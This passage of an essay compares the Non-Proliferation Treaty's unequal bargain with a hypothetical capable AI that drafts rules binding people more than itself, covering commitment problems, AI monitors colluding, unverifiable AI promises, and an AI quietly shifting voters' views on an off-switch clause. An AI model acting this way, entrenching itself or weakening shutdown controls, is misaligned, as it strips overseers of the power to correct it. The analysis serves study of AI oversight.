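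Moyn's complaint about the history is fair, because the book's account fits Western Europe and Japan much better than Vietnam, which it hardly discusses. His argument about the missing line is also right, but it proves less than he suggests. In 1900 Egyptians had no lawful way to end the British occupation. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told the American troops to leave, and they left. Anyone who calls both relationships domination still has to explain this difference, which mattered a great deal to the French. Moyn himself allows that a hegemony can become more liberal.

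### Six questions of degree

The same institution can greatly restrain a dominant power and also greatly entrench it. The hypothetical victor who settled for winning seven disputes in ten won fewer than it could have at its peak and more than it otherwise would have in its decline, so it makes no sense to ask whether its rules were "really" restraint.

It makes more sense to ask how much each side gives up and gains, and the arguments of Ikenberry and his critics suggest six ways to find out.

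| Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Has the rule ever cost its author something it wanted? | A case where the author wanted an outcome badly, judging by records from before the decision, and gave it up because of the rule |
| Who may amend it? | The amendment clause, and any changes that members made over the author's objection |
| Who interprets it? | Which body settles disputes, who controls that body, and how often the author loses |
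| What does exit cost each side? | What happened to members that left, and what the leader would lose by leaving |
| Do weaker members do better than they would without it? | A comparison with similar states outside, or with the situation before the leader began to change it |
| Did they form their aims independently? | Records of what they wanted before the institution existed |

The answer to each question could count against Ikenberry or his critics, so this approach avoids the complaint that a Gramscian theory can explain any outcome.

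### A treaty with two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a good case on which to try the questions because its inequality is explicit, and a good test should detect it. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All the others have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

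The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and France and China did not join until 1992. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts, which mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and gave the treaty unlimited duration. States without nuclear weapons got both points changed. Mexico pressed for a binding promise on disarmament, which became Article VI. It obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. Italy and others wanted a time limit, and the final text called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should continue.

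### What it has cost the nuclear powers

The treaty forbids the five to give nuclear weapons to anyone. This required the United States to give up a plan from the early 1960s for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which would have given West Germany a share in the weapons. Moscow would not agree to a treaty that permitted the fleet, and President Lyndon Johnson let the plan die, though he had already lost interest in it and Britain disliked it. The United States also kept an older arrangement, in which it stores its own bombs at allied bases for allied aircraft to carry in a war. Washington holds that no transfer takes place unless war breaks out, and that the treaty would then no longer apply.

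Article VI has required less sacrifice. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when both governments had their own reasons to save money and lower the danger, so it doesn't show that the promise made them do anything they would otherwise have refused.

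A sharper test came soon after the review conference of 2000, where all the parties, including the United States, had agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament. One step was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. President George W. Bush wanted such defences, and in December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty.

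### Inspectors for some, no judge for others

States without nuclear weapons must open their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to, although they have volunteered some civilian sites. The IAEA strengthened its inspections after it uncovered undeclared programmes in the 1990s, according to Anadolu's news explainer *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. If the agency's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, where the same five powers have vetoes.

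No inspectors check whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, and Article VI sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce this duty in 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went forward. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss it. The court held that the two countries had not yet been in a legal dispute when the islands sued, so it never considered whether Britain had met its obligation to negotiate.

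### How the weaker members gave up their vote

An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that is on the IAEA's Board at the time. A Board member such as Argentina or Japan can therefore also block an amendment, but only while it has a seat. Nobody has ever amended the treaty, and an amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

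The 1995 decision to extend the treaty was different, because it needed only a simple majority and the five nuclear powers had no veto. Indonesia, Iran and several others wanted to renew the treaty for twenty-five years at a time, which would have given members a regular chance to ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. The United States campaigned hard to make it permanent, and more than a hundred governments eventually sponsored that proposal. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the states without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a promise to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

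Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is still not in force. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall that the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. The weaker members had traded a permanent concession for promises that the nuclear powers could still fail to keep.

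But a country that fears its neighbour's nuclear ambitions has reason to want a permanent ban, since a treaty that might lapse in 2020 would have encouraged both countries to prepare for its end. Naivety and American pressure therefore don't fully explain why these states accepted one.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties met again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 but did not agree on a final document, which needs unanimous approval. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers disagreed sharply about one another's arsenals and about nuclear testing but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons.

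The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the conference cut or weakened, including the urgency of disarmament, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. It also lists the principle that indefinite extension "does not imply indefinite possession". Many governments had understood the 1995 extension on those terms, but the nuclear powers would not repeat the principle in 2026.

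The states without nuclear weapons did win one argument. The United States tried to remove the draft's support for the test ban, and a large majority kept it in.

None of this text took effect, because the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, found no consensus and did not put the draft forward. American diplomats insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and this was the main obstacle. Iran rejected the line and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, treats the failure as a deadlock over a single regional issue, like those of 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also identifies Iran as the primary cause, but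 suggests another dispute might have had the same effect. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the lack of new disarmament steps to the five. These explanations are broadly compatible, since the dispute over Iran blocked a document that would have contained little anyway because of the conduct of the five.

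The American delegation said it had been ready to accept the final draft, which by then required very little of the United States. Washington also lost little on disarmament when the draft failed, because the treaty remains in force and the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons under it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them that it is wrong to assume others will keep honoring their promises regardless.

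### Who can afford to leave

The withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the same for every party. A state must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006 and has been under heavy sanctions since. Most states that left would also lose access to foreign reactors and fuel. Iran's experience shows that staying does not guarantee safety for a state suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

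The United States would not need to leave the treaty to keep its weapons, and by leaving it would lose the other members' promise not to build their own, which is very valuable to it. This gives the weaker members some power, but only if they act together. A single member that threatens to leave mostly endangers itself. If thirty threatened at once, they would frighten all five nuclear powers, but they have never come close to doing so.

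India shows that the consequences of staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can also depend on the United States. India never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear exporters to let India buy reactors and fuel anyway.

### Are states without the bomb better off?

The treaty's value to a weaker state depends less on the five than on its neighbours. Imagine two neighbours that would each prefer a region without nuclear weapons. Each gets 10 if neither builds them and 4 if both do. If only one builds them, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbour is building. Then a state can expect:

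- 10 − 9*p* if it holds back
- 7 − 3*p* if it builds

A state gains from building only when *p* is above one half. Neither state wants an arms race, but fear alone could start one. Inspections keep *p* low, and each neighbour can then gain up to 6 even if the five never give up a warhead.

The record is consistent with this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Chatham House calls the record on preventing the spread of weapons impressive by historical standards, but that is an expert's judgement and does not show that the treaty was the cause. States with no interest in a bomb lose nothing by signing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in 2016 by estimating how inclined each state already was to make such commitments, and still found that members were less likely to pursue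 nuclear weapons. American pressure is probably partly responsible too. South Korea, for example, gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s after Washington threatened to withdraw its support.

Most members without nuclear weapons are probably better off than they would be with no treaty, but that is an easy standard to meet. Krasner's point about the Pareto frontier applies here, because several possible treaties could have reassured neighbouring states, and the powerful got one that required very little of them. A treaty with disarmament deadlines might have been fairer, but the superpowers might have refused to sign it, so nobody can say how much more the weaker states could have got.

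### Whose idea was it?

Ireland, which has never belonged to NATO or had its own nuclear programme, began the campaign at the United Nations in 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject in 1961. Latin American governments signed their own treaty against nuclear weapons in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature. Many states therefore wanted to stop the spread of these weapons before the NPT existed, and did not acquire that aim from it.

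The states without nuclear weapons also wanted disarmament, and they still do. In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a balance of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning the weapons, over the objections of all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If the NPT was meant to make its weaker members content with their status, it has failed with most of them.

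America's allies are harder to judge. Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, yet it has stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons because it relies on American nuclear protection. Its government may have decided independently that it needs this protection against China and North Korea. But Japan has also been an American ally since 1951, which gives it good reason to want what the alliance can supply.

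### Which tests can a careful designer fake?

The six answers differ. The treaty does well on benefits and independent aims, but badly on interpretation and on how much it burdens the states that wrote it. Amendment favours the five, except for one decision that the others gave up in 1995. Leaving would hurt a weaker state that left alone, and could hurt the five if many left together. These answers can't be averaged into a score, because the benefit of calmer neighbours does not make up for having no judge to interpret the treaty. A fairer conclusion, which both Ikenberry and Moyn could accept, is that the NPT entrenches five powers and that most of the others would still rather have it than not.

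The NPT's drafters wrote its inequality into the text, but a designer who wanted to hide an inequality would find some of the tests easier to pass than others. Formal equality is the easiest. The state that writes the rules can safely offer every member the same vote, veto and right to leave, as long as the first version already suits it and leaving would hurt the others more. A unanimity rule also looks generous, but it protects the original text, as it does at the WTO. The American veto at the IMF is easier to see, because anyone can work it out from the voting shares.

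An institution's designer can also set the baseline for comparison by first making conditions worse for countries outside it, as the United States and Europe did when they left the old GATT. The remedy is to use a baseline from before the leader began to act, though people will argue about the date.

Losses are harder to fake, but a leader gives up little by accepting small ones. It can obey the rule in ten minor cases and then defy it in the eleventh, or pretend to want something and then concede it. A loss is better evidence of restraint when the leader had already spent money or political effort on what it gave up. Frequent rulings against the leader by an independent court it founded are also good evidence, until the leader disables the court, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. A leader that keeps losing on matters it cares about and leaves the court alone is restrained,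 whatever it privately intended.

An institution's designer has the least control over what people wrote before the institution existed. Nobody could have planted the Irish proposal of 1958 to make the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) look popular. But such evidence becomes less useful as the membership changes. Most people alive today were born after the NPT took effect, so when one of them calls it a fair bargain, they have no earlier opinion to compare that with.

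## Could a capable AI bind people more tightly than itself while appearing restrained?

The superpowers that drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were far stronger than Mexico or Italy, but their diplomats were no cleverer than the Mexicans and Italians who got the draft changed. A capable AI might be much better at drafting rules than the people bound by them. Suppose such an AI proposes rules for both itself and people, or helps a government write them. The rules visibly limit both sides, and the AI obeys all of them. Over the following years, the rules often stop people from doing what they want but hardly ever stop the AI.

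This would be asymmetric binding by an AI. The AI could do it without breaking any rule, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

The worry assumes only that the AI acts as if it had aims of its own. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats preferences in this sense, as a summary of what a system reliably does, which leaves open whether the system feels anything.

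### Ten kinds of action: a made-up illustration

An agreement between people and an AI might list ten kinds of action, such as building a power station or releasing a new organism. Neither side may take a listed action without the other's consent, but both may do anything else freely. When they sign, the list covers about half of what each side does.

People then mostly keep doing the kinds of things they have always done, while the AI moves into activities nobody thought to list. Twenty years later, the list covers nine tenths of what people want to do and one fifth of what the AI does.

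| | Of 100 things people want to do | Of 100 things the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Need the other side's consent | 90 | 20 |
| Free | 10 | 80 |

People now have to ask the AI's permission 90 times, while the AI has to ask theirs only 20 times. This gives the AI more bargaining power, because it has more chances to ask for something in return. It could seem generous by approving 80 of the 90 requests without asking for anything, and still block the ten that mattered most to it.

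The result depends heavily on the rule that unlisted actions need no consent. If the agreement instead required consent for everything except the ten listed kinds, people would need consent for 10 things in 100 and the AI for 80. But that would delay the AI's useful new work as well as its dangerous work. Regularly updating the list would be a milder remedy, but only if the AI could not veto the updates. A veto would protect the original list, as the WTO's consensus rule protects its patent rules.

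These numbers would not prove that the AI had planned anything, since an honest drafter who listed the dangers known at the time could have produced the same text. Of the six questions about restraint and entrenchment, the ones about votes and amendment would have reassuring answers. Only a comparison of what each side had actually given up because of the rules would reveal the problem.

### Foresight

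In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people with opposed interests can agree on fair general rules when none of them can tell whom the rules will favour. If one drafter forecasts much better than the others, it alone can tell. An AI would have a further advantage with the ten-item list, since it would know more than people do about its own likely next actions.

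A flaw in Estonian gambling legislation shows how much a single clause can matter. It let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the government about €2 million a month. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a member of the public found problems in the text with a homemade AI tool. AI helped the public in that case, but the worry here is about an AI that can predict which clause will matter in twenty years, which is much harder than finding a flaw in a text.

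### Command of the text

Governments have begun to let AI write drafts. In 2023, the American congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution about AI. He called it the first piece of federal legislation written by an AI. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no American regulation limits this use of AI or requires a person to draft legislative text. The governor of Virginia has ordered all state agencies to use one company's AI to look for regulations they can cut.

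In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write regulations. Officials thought it could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department's chief lawyer said a draft should take no more than twenty minutes and that "we want good enough". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule it had not yet published, according to ScheerPost's *Government by AI* (2026). In 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026).

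An official who must quickly approve a rule of several hundred pages will probably check whether it makes sense, but working out whom it will favour in ten years takes much longer. Even ordinary mistakes take work to correct. The office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives has 78 attorneys, and it prepared 30,494 bills in the last full Congress. In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Stan (2026) relays a complaint by a person who has advised the office. The complaint is that correcting AI-drafted bills takes longer than writing them from scratch.

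Other governments have kept people more involved. Britain used an AI tool to sort more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on the water industry. Stokel-Walker reports that the sorting took about two hours and that experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in combining tasks. In April 2025, it announced a system that officials expected to automate 70 per cent of lawmaking, according to The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025). The government's site, UAE Legislation, describes a system that helps conceive and draft a regulation, measures its effects, and uses government data to monitor and enforce it at once. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that under the plan, people set the parameters and review the drafts. That safeguards the drafting, but whoever interprets a rule can change its effect without changing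 the text, and a system that measures compliance has to decide what counts as a breach. If the system also reports on how well the law is working, ministers may have little independent evidence for correcting it.

### Dependence

People could keep every formal right over an AI and still find those rights harder to use each year. A hospital that has run its records and rosters through an AI for ten years can't suddenly switch it off, even if the contract allows it. Similarly, Mexico kept the right to leave NAFTA, but leaving became harder as its factories came to depend on the agreement.

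This can happen without a threat. A firm that refuses to use a cheap and capable AI may lose customers to one that uses it, so the AI's arrival worsens the position of those who would have preferred no change. That is close to go-it-alone power, though the pressure would come from other people's choices as much as from the AI's.

Lawmaking has not clearly reached this point. AI-written bills from staffers apparently slow down the House drafting office. New Zealand's drafting office tried using AI for explanatory notes, which describe what each clause does, and considered the risk of over-reliance when it designed the trial.

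### The rule that won a vote

An AI has designed a rule that people preferred to rules designed by humans, although only in a game. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) put players in groups of four and gave them coins each round. One player always got 10 coins, and the other three each got the same number, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then paid out according to a rule.

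The researchers compared three familiar rules with one designed by an AI. The first shared the fund equally, which let people benefit from others' contributions without making their own. The second paid players in proportion to the coins they put in, which preserved the rich player's advantage. The third paid them in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in. If the rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in 1 of 2, everyone had given half, so everyone got 3.2 coins back. The rich player lost 1.8 coins that round and had good reason to give less in the next.

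To design the AI's rule, the researchers first trained neural networks to play and vote as earlier human players had. They then had another system adjust its payout rule to win as many of these simulated votes as possible. New groups of people played for real money, with ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use again.

The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against payment by the amount players put in, and 54.5 per cent against payment by the share of their own coins that they put in. It resembled the last of these, but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players got 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4 per cent against its closest rival, which was not reliably different from an even split. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former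 players to set the payouts and paid them for each vote they won. The AI's rule won 63.3 per cent of votes against theirs.

The AI had no coins in the game, so it could not have favoured itself. But the experiment shows that a system can find rules people will vote for without anyone telling it what is fair. A designer with a stake could use the same skill to look for the most self-serving rule that would still pass, and a rule that wins two thirds of the vote could lose some support and still pass. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", and they accept that a method based on votes can neglect minorities.

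In one of their failed designs, they trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich player but needed that player's contributions. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less.

In a later game, a shared pool of resources lasted only if players gave back some of what they received. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI did best by being generous when the pool was full and temporarily giving less to players who returned little. After studying the AI's behaviour, the researchers wrote a simpler rule they could explain. It worked about as well, and players liked it more.

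### Has an AI written rules in its own favour?

Nobody has shown that the AI in any of these cases wrote rules in its own favour. The complaints about AI-written law concern errors, bias and haste. This is only limited reassurance, because a reviewer looking for a wrong cross-reference is unlikely to notice a clause that will favour AI systems later.

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models scored their own summaries above others that human judges thought equally good. This bias is much milder than a tendency to draft a self-serving constitution, but it does suggest that an AI should not be the only judge of rules that an AI has drafted.

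### Bargaining with a party that is getting stronger

Ikenberry's victor has a reason to want lasting rules because it is at its peak and expects to decline. An AI whose abilities were still growing would expect to gain power, so it would do better to agree to rules it could renegotiate later or limits it expected to outgrow. In this respect, people are in the position of the United States in 1945, with the most power they are likely to have and good reason to settle the rules early.

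Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why such a settlement would be difficult. War is destructive, so two sides that agree on who would win can usually find a division that both prefer to fighting. Agreement is harder when one side will be stronger next year and cannot be held to this year's terms. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem.

In a made-up example, people and an AI share a pot worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy a fifth of the pot in both periods, and the winner would keep the rest. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting would be worth 0.8 × 80 × 2 = 128 to them and 32 to the AI. A deal that gave people 70 and the AI 30 in each period would be better for both, with totals of 140 and 60.

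Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 95 per cent by the second period. A war would then be worth 76 to it, so it would have no reason to leave people more than 24. Even if it gave people the whole pot in the first period, they would finish with at most 124, less than the 128 they expect from fighting at once. They would therefore fight, although both sides would prefer the 70–30 deal if people could rely on the AI to keep it.

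Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, since bargaining can keep up with gradual change more easily. Some bargains would also shift power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so a compromise over one is hard to reach. He suggests better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on how fast they grow, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. Including AI systems in those institutions might give them a reason to accept the rules, but it would also let them help write the rules.

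He limits his argument to AI with roughly human power. A much more powerful system would have little to fear from a war with people, and so little reason to bargain.

### What people can withhold

Mohseni's model covers these more unequal cases. It asks when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. People have two kinds of leverage in the model. The AI may need what they supply, such as labour and chips, or they may be able to impose costs on it if talks fail. Let *θ* be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people, *γ* the cost people could impose, as a share of that output, and *x* the share of resources people need to live as well as before. An acceptable deal can exist only if

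*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

Suppose that people need 30 per cent of resources. If the AI would lose half its output without them and they have no way to damage it, it gains by leaving them anything up to 50 per cent. Once it would lose only 20 per cent without them, it will leave them at most 20 per cent, which is less than they need. If they could also destroy 15 per cent of its output, it would leave them up to 35 per cent. But if its output then grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, that damage would fall from 15 per cent of its output to 1.5 per cent.

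An AI can therefore offer people a peaceful deal that they are right to accept but that still leaves them worse off than before the AI existed. Gruber makes the same argument about weaker states. Mohseni also finds that whoever controls a supply the AI can't get elsewhere has the leverage. If several groups can each provide it, they undercut one another. So control of the world's advanced chips might protect a small group of people for a long time without doing much for everyone else.

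The model doesn't show that AI will become independent of people. Mohseni assumes that independence grows with ability. He accepts that the results would be different if new tasks for people kept appearing, that economic growth would make people cheaper to support, and that an AI with limited goals might have no use for what people own. He also claims that an independent AI would need almost perfect alignment, meaning that it gave people's wellbeing nearly all the weight in its decisions, but this claim depends on the AI's goals being insatiable.

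Law does not remove the difficulty. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they would gain from continued trade with people. Mohseni replies that these gains disappear as the AI stops needing what people sell. Someone would then have to enforce any law that still bound the AI, and he concludes that "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". If the enforcer is another AI, people have to ask what that AI will do. Schweller's dilemma raised the same problem for states.

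A goal of protecting people's welfare does not entail preserving their power to overrule, as Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues.

### Would a superintelligence keep its promises?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say no in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that people can still shut down. It offers people a good future if they let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

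They give two reasons to refuse. First, they think human honour is an accident of evolution in small groups whose members had to deal with one another repeatedly, and training is unlikely to reproduce it exactly. Second, the AI would have no practical reason to keep its word, since people could no longer punish it. Even among humans, honour has often failed when one side became much stronger. European settlers broke many treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, although they kept some.

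Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the harder case, in which the AI is sincere. People still could not tell whether it would keep its promise as it grew, and the AI might not know either. They compare the offer to a used car worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, a buyer should want at least an 80 per cent chance that it runs, and a salesman's confidence doesn't raise that chance. People would need far better odds before staking their future, and the AI could design any test it offered them.

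In some research, programs that could read each other's code cooperated after each proved that the other would too. Promises between AIs might therefore be more reliable than an AI's promises to people, who cannot read its mind in that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that people could not verify a powerful AI's promise than that the AI would break it. They grant that weaker AIs may keep deals. Developers train current systems on a great deal of human writing about promises and reward them for behaving well, but nobody knows how much of the effect would last in a far more capable system. That uncertainty is enough to support their case against relying on a promise, but not their prediction that the AI would break it.

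### How could a strong party make itself believed?

States face a version of this problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, so that they would be less likely to attack first. They identify two difficulties. The power shift problem is that a penalty that matters to the United States today may be trivial once it is much stronger. The type shift problem is that an aggressive government may replace a peaceful one, or a peaceful one may change its mind when domination becomes possible.

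A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake. This restrains the government best when it will need others' trust again, and a state with overwhelming power might not. Reputation would have the same weakness as a restraint on an AI. It could work quite well if the system had to win customers every month, but poorly if it no longer needed any.

Making a large sacrifice in advance does not help much either. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone, so it will willingly make the same sacrifice. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a long record of good behaviour while people can still shut it down. Such a record is welcome, but an AI with hostile aims would have at least as much reason to build one.

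Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the strong party loses if it breaks its word. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize them if the United States broke the agreement. This arrangement would carry over easily to AI, because people already own the chips that AI systems run on. But the deposit has to be worth more than the AI would gain by breaking the agreement. If the AI would gain 10 by breaking it today but 100 by breaking it in ten years, a deposit of 15 would deter it only at first. People would also have to be willing to cut off the AI's access to the chips, which becomes harder as they come to depend on its work.

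Patell and Guest's strongest option is to make the feared action impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. A state might build weapons that can only respond to an attack, or AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. This idea suits an AI better than a state, because people can shape an AI before they use it, whereas nobody could have designed the United States without an army. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, that outsiders would struggle to confirm that no secret system existed, and that a safe system might help to build an unsafe successor. A guarantee that nobody could ever change would also preserve any mistake in it.

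They conclude that credible restraint would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States would gain such power, and easier if rivals were unsure. Several weak measures together might then reassure a rival enough to prevent an attack. That reasoning applies less well to AI, because people deciding whether to give an AI power they can't take back need much more reassurance than a rival state deciding whether to start a war.

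### An author that changed its own limits

The AI developer Anthropic provides a recent human example of the type shift problem. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It replaced the policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

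Anthropic made the change openly, and there was a serious argument for it, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one go ahead. But the company had written the limit and could rewrite it without the agreement of the people it was meant to protect. It changed the pledge under competitive pressure, which is roughly what Glaser would predict for a promise that becomes hard to keep. People made this decision, so it isn't evidence of how an AI would behave, but it does show why the party a limit restrains should not be the only one with the power to amend it.

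### How an AI differs from a hegemon

Scholars of the liberal order cannot replay 1945 to see what the United States would have proposed if it had been weak. But a developer can ask the same AI to draft the same agreement a thousand times, and tell it in half of them that the rules will bind another party instead of itself. If the drafts were stricter when the AI was not the one bound, that would be good evidence of bias. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the AI might have recognised the test and behaved differently.

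People can also retrain or replace an AI, at least while they control the machines it runs on. And they can sometimes understand the rule an AI designs even when they can't understand the AI itself. Koster and colleagues could plot their AI's entire payout rule on one chart because the system had no memory of earlier rounds. A legal code written by a large language model would be much harder to summarise.

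Rival AI systems might check one another. One company's AI could look for clauses in another's draft that favour AI systems or their owners, as the Estonian tool looked for mistakes. Competition would also let people bargain for better terms, although Mohseni finds that it can't raise people's share above what the AIs would lose without them. But rivals sometimes work together, as the United States and the European Community did when they closed the Uruguay Round, and as the five nuclear powers did in 2026 to weaken language about disarmament.

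In Mohseni's model, monitoring can fail if the monitors come from the population they watch. Suppose that well-behaved AIs leave people 30 per cent of resources, while others leave them nothing and so grow faster. Monitors catch 60 per cent of the offenders and confiscate everything they have. The expected penalty is then twice the gain from offending, and the offenders die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, fewer of them do their job as the offenders spread. Once offenders make up more than half the population (1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.6), they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

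An AI may also have no interests of its own. A rule that favours it would then favour the company or government that controls it, and the older arguments about powerful states and classes would apply with few changes. This version of the worry is much less speculative. American congressional staff already use commercial chatbots to draft bills, and Congress will have to pass laws about the companies that make them. There is no sign that any company has tried to influence legislation in this way, but a government would be sensible not to rely on one supplier's system to draft that supplier's regulations.

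A capable AI could differ from a dominant state most in ability. The strongest state in history still needed other countries' markets and bases, and it negotiated with people who could understand anything its lawyers wrote. India had little power in the Uruguay Round, yet it later used the wording of the patent agreement to refuse patents on minor changes to known drugs. People who could not understand an agreement written by an AI would have no such chance unless another AI explained it, and they would then need a reason to believe the explanation.

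## Could AI shape what people want from the rules they share with it?

In the coin game that Koster and colleagues ran, the AI could change the payout rule but not the players' tastes, so its share of the vote was a fair sign of whether the rule suited them. An AI that people consulted every day about work, money and politics could also win a vote by changing what the voters wanted.

Suppose 100 people vote on an agreement with an AI, and one clause limits when people may switch the AI off. At first, 40 of them approve. If the AI drops the clause, 65 approve. The AI could instead keep the clause and, over several years of ordinary conversations, lead 25 of the other 60 to care less about being able to switch it off. The count is 65 in both cases, so no one could tell from the vote alone whether the AI had improved the agreement or changed what the voters wanted.

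The power to shape what people want is the most serious version of the worry about binding by an AI, because people who no longer mind an unfair rule won't object to it. Lukes described how some people hold this power over others. Scholars of the liberal order have looked for its effects mainly on ministers and economists, since few others dealt with the order's institutions. But an AI may also reach people outside that group, such as a Bolivian farmer who has never met anyone from the IMF but talks to a chatbot every evening.

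Someone might also care less about the switch for a good reason, such as learning that the AI had run the local hospital safely for ten years. Their approval alone would not show whether they had learned something or had drifted.

### Culture that no longer needs people

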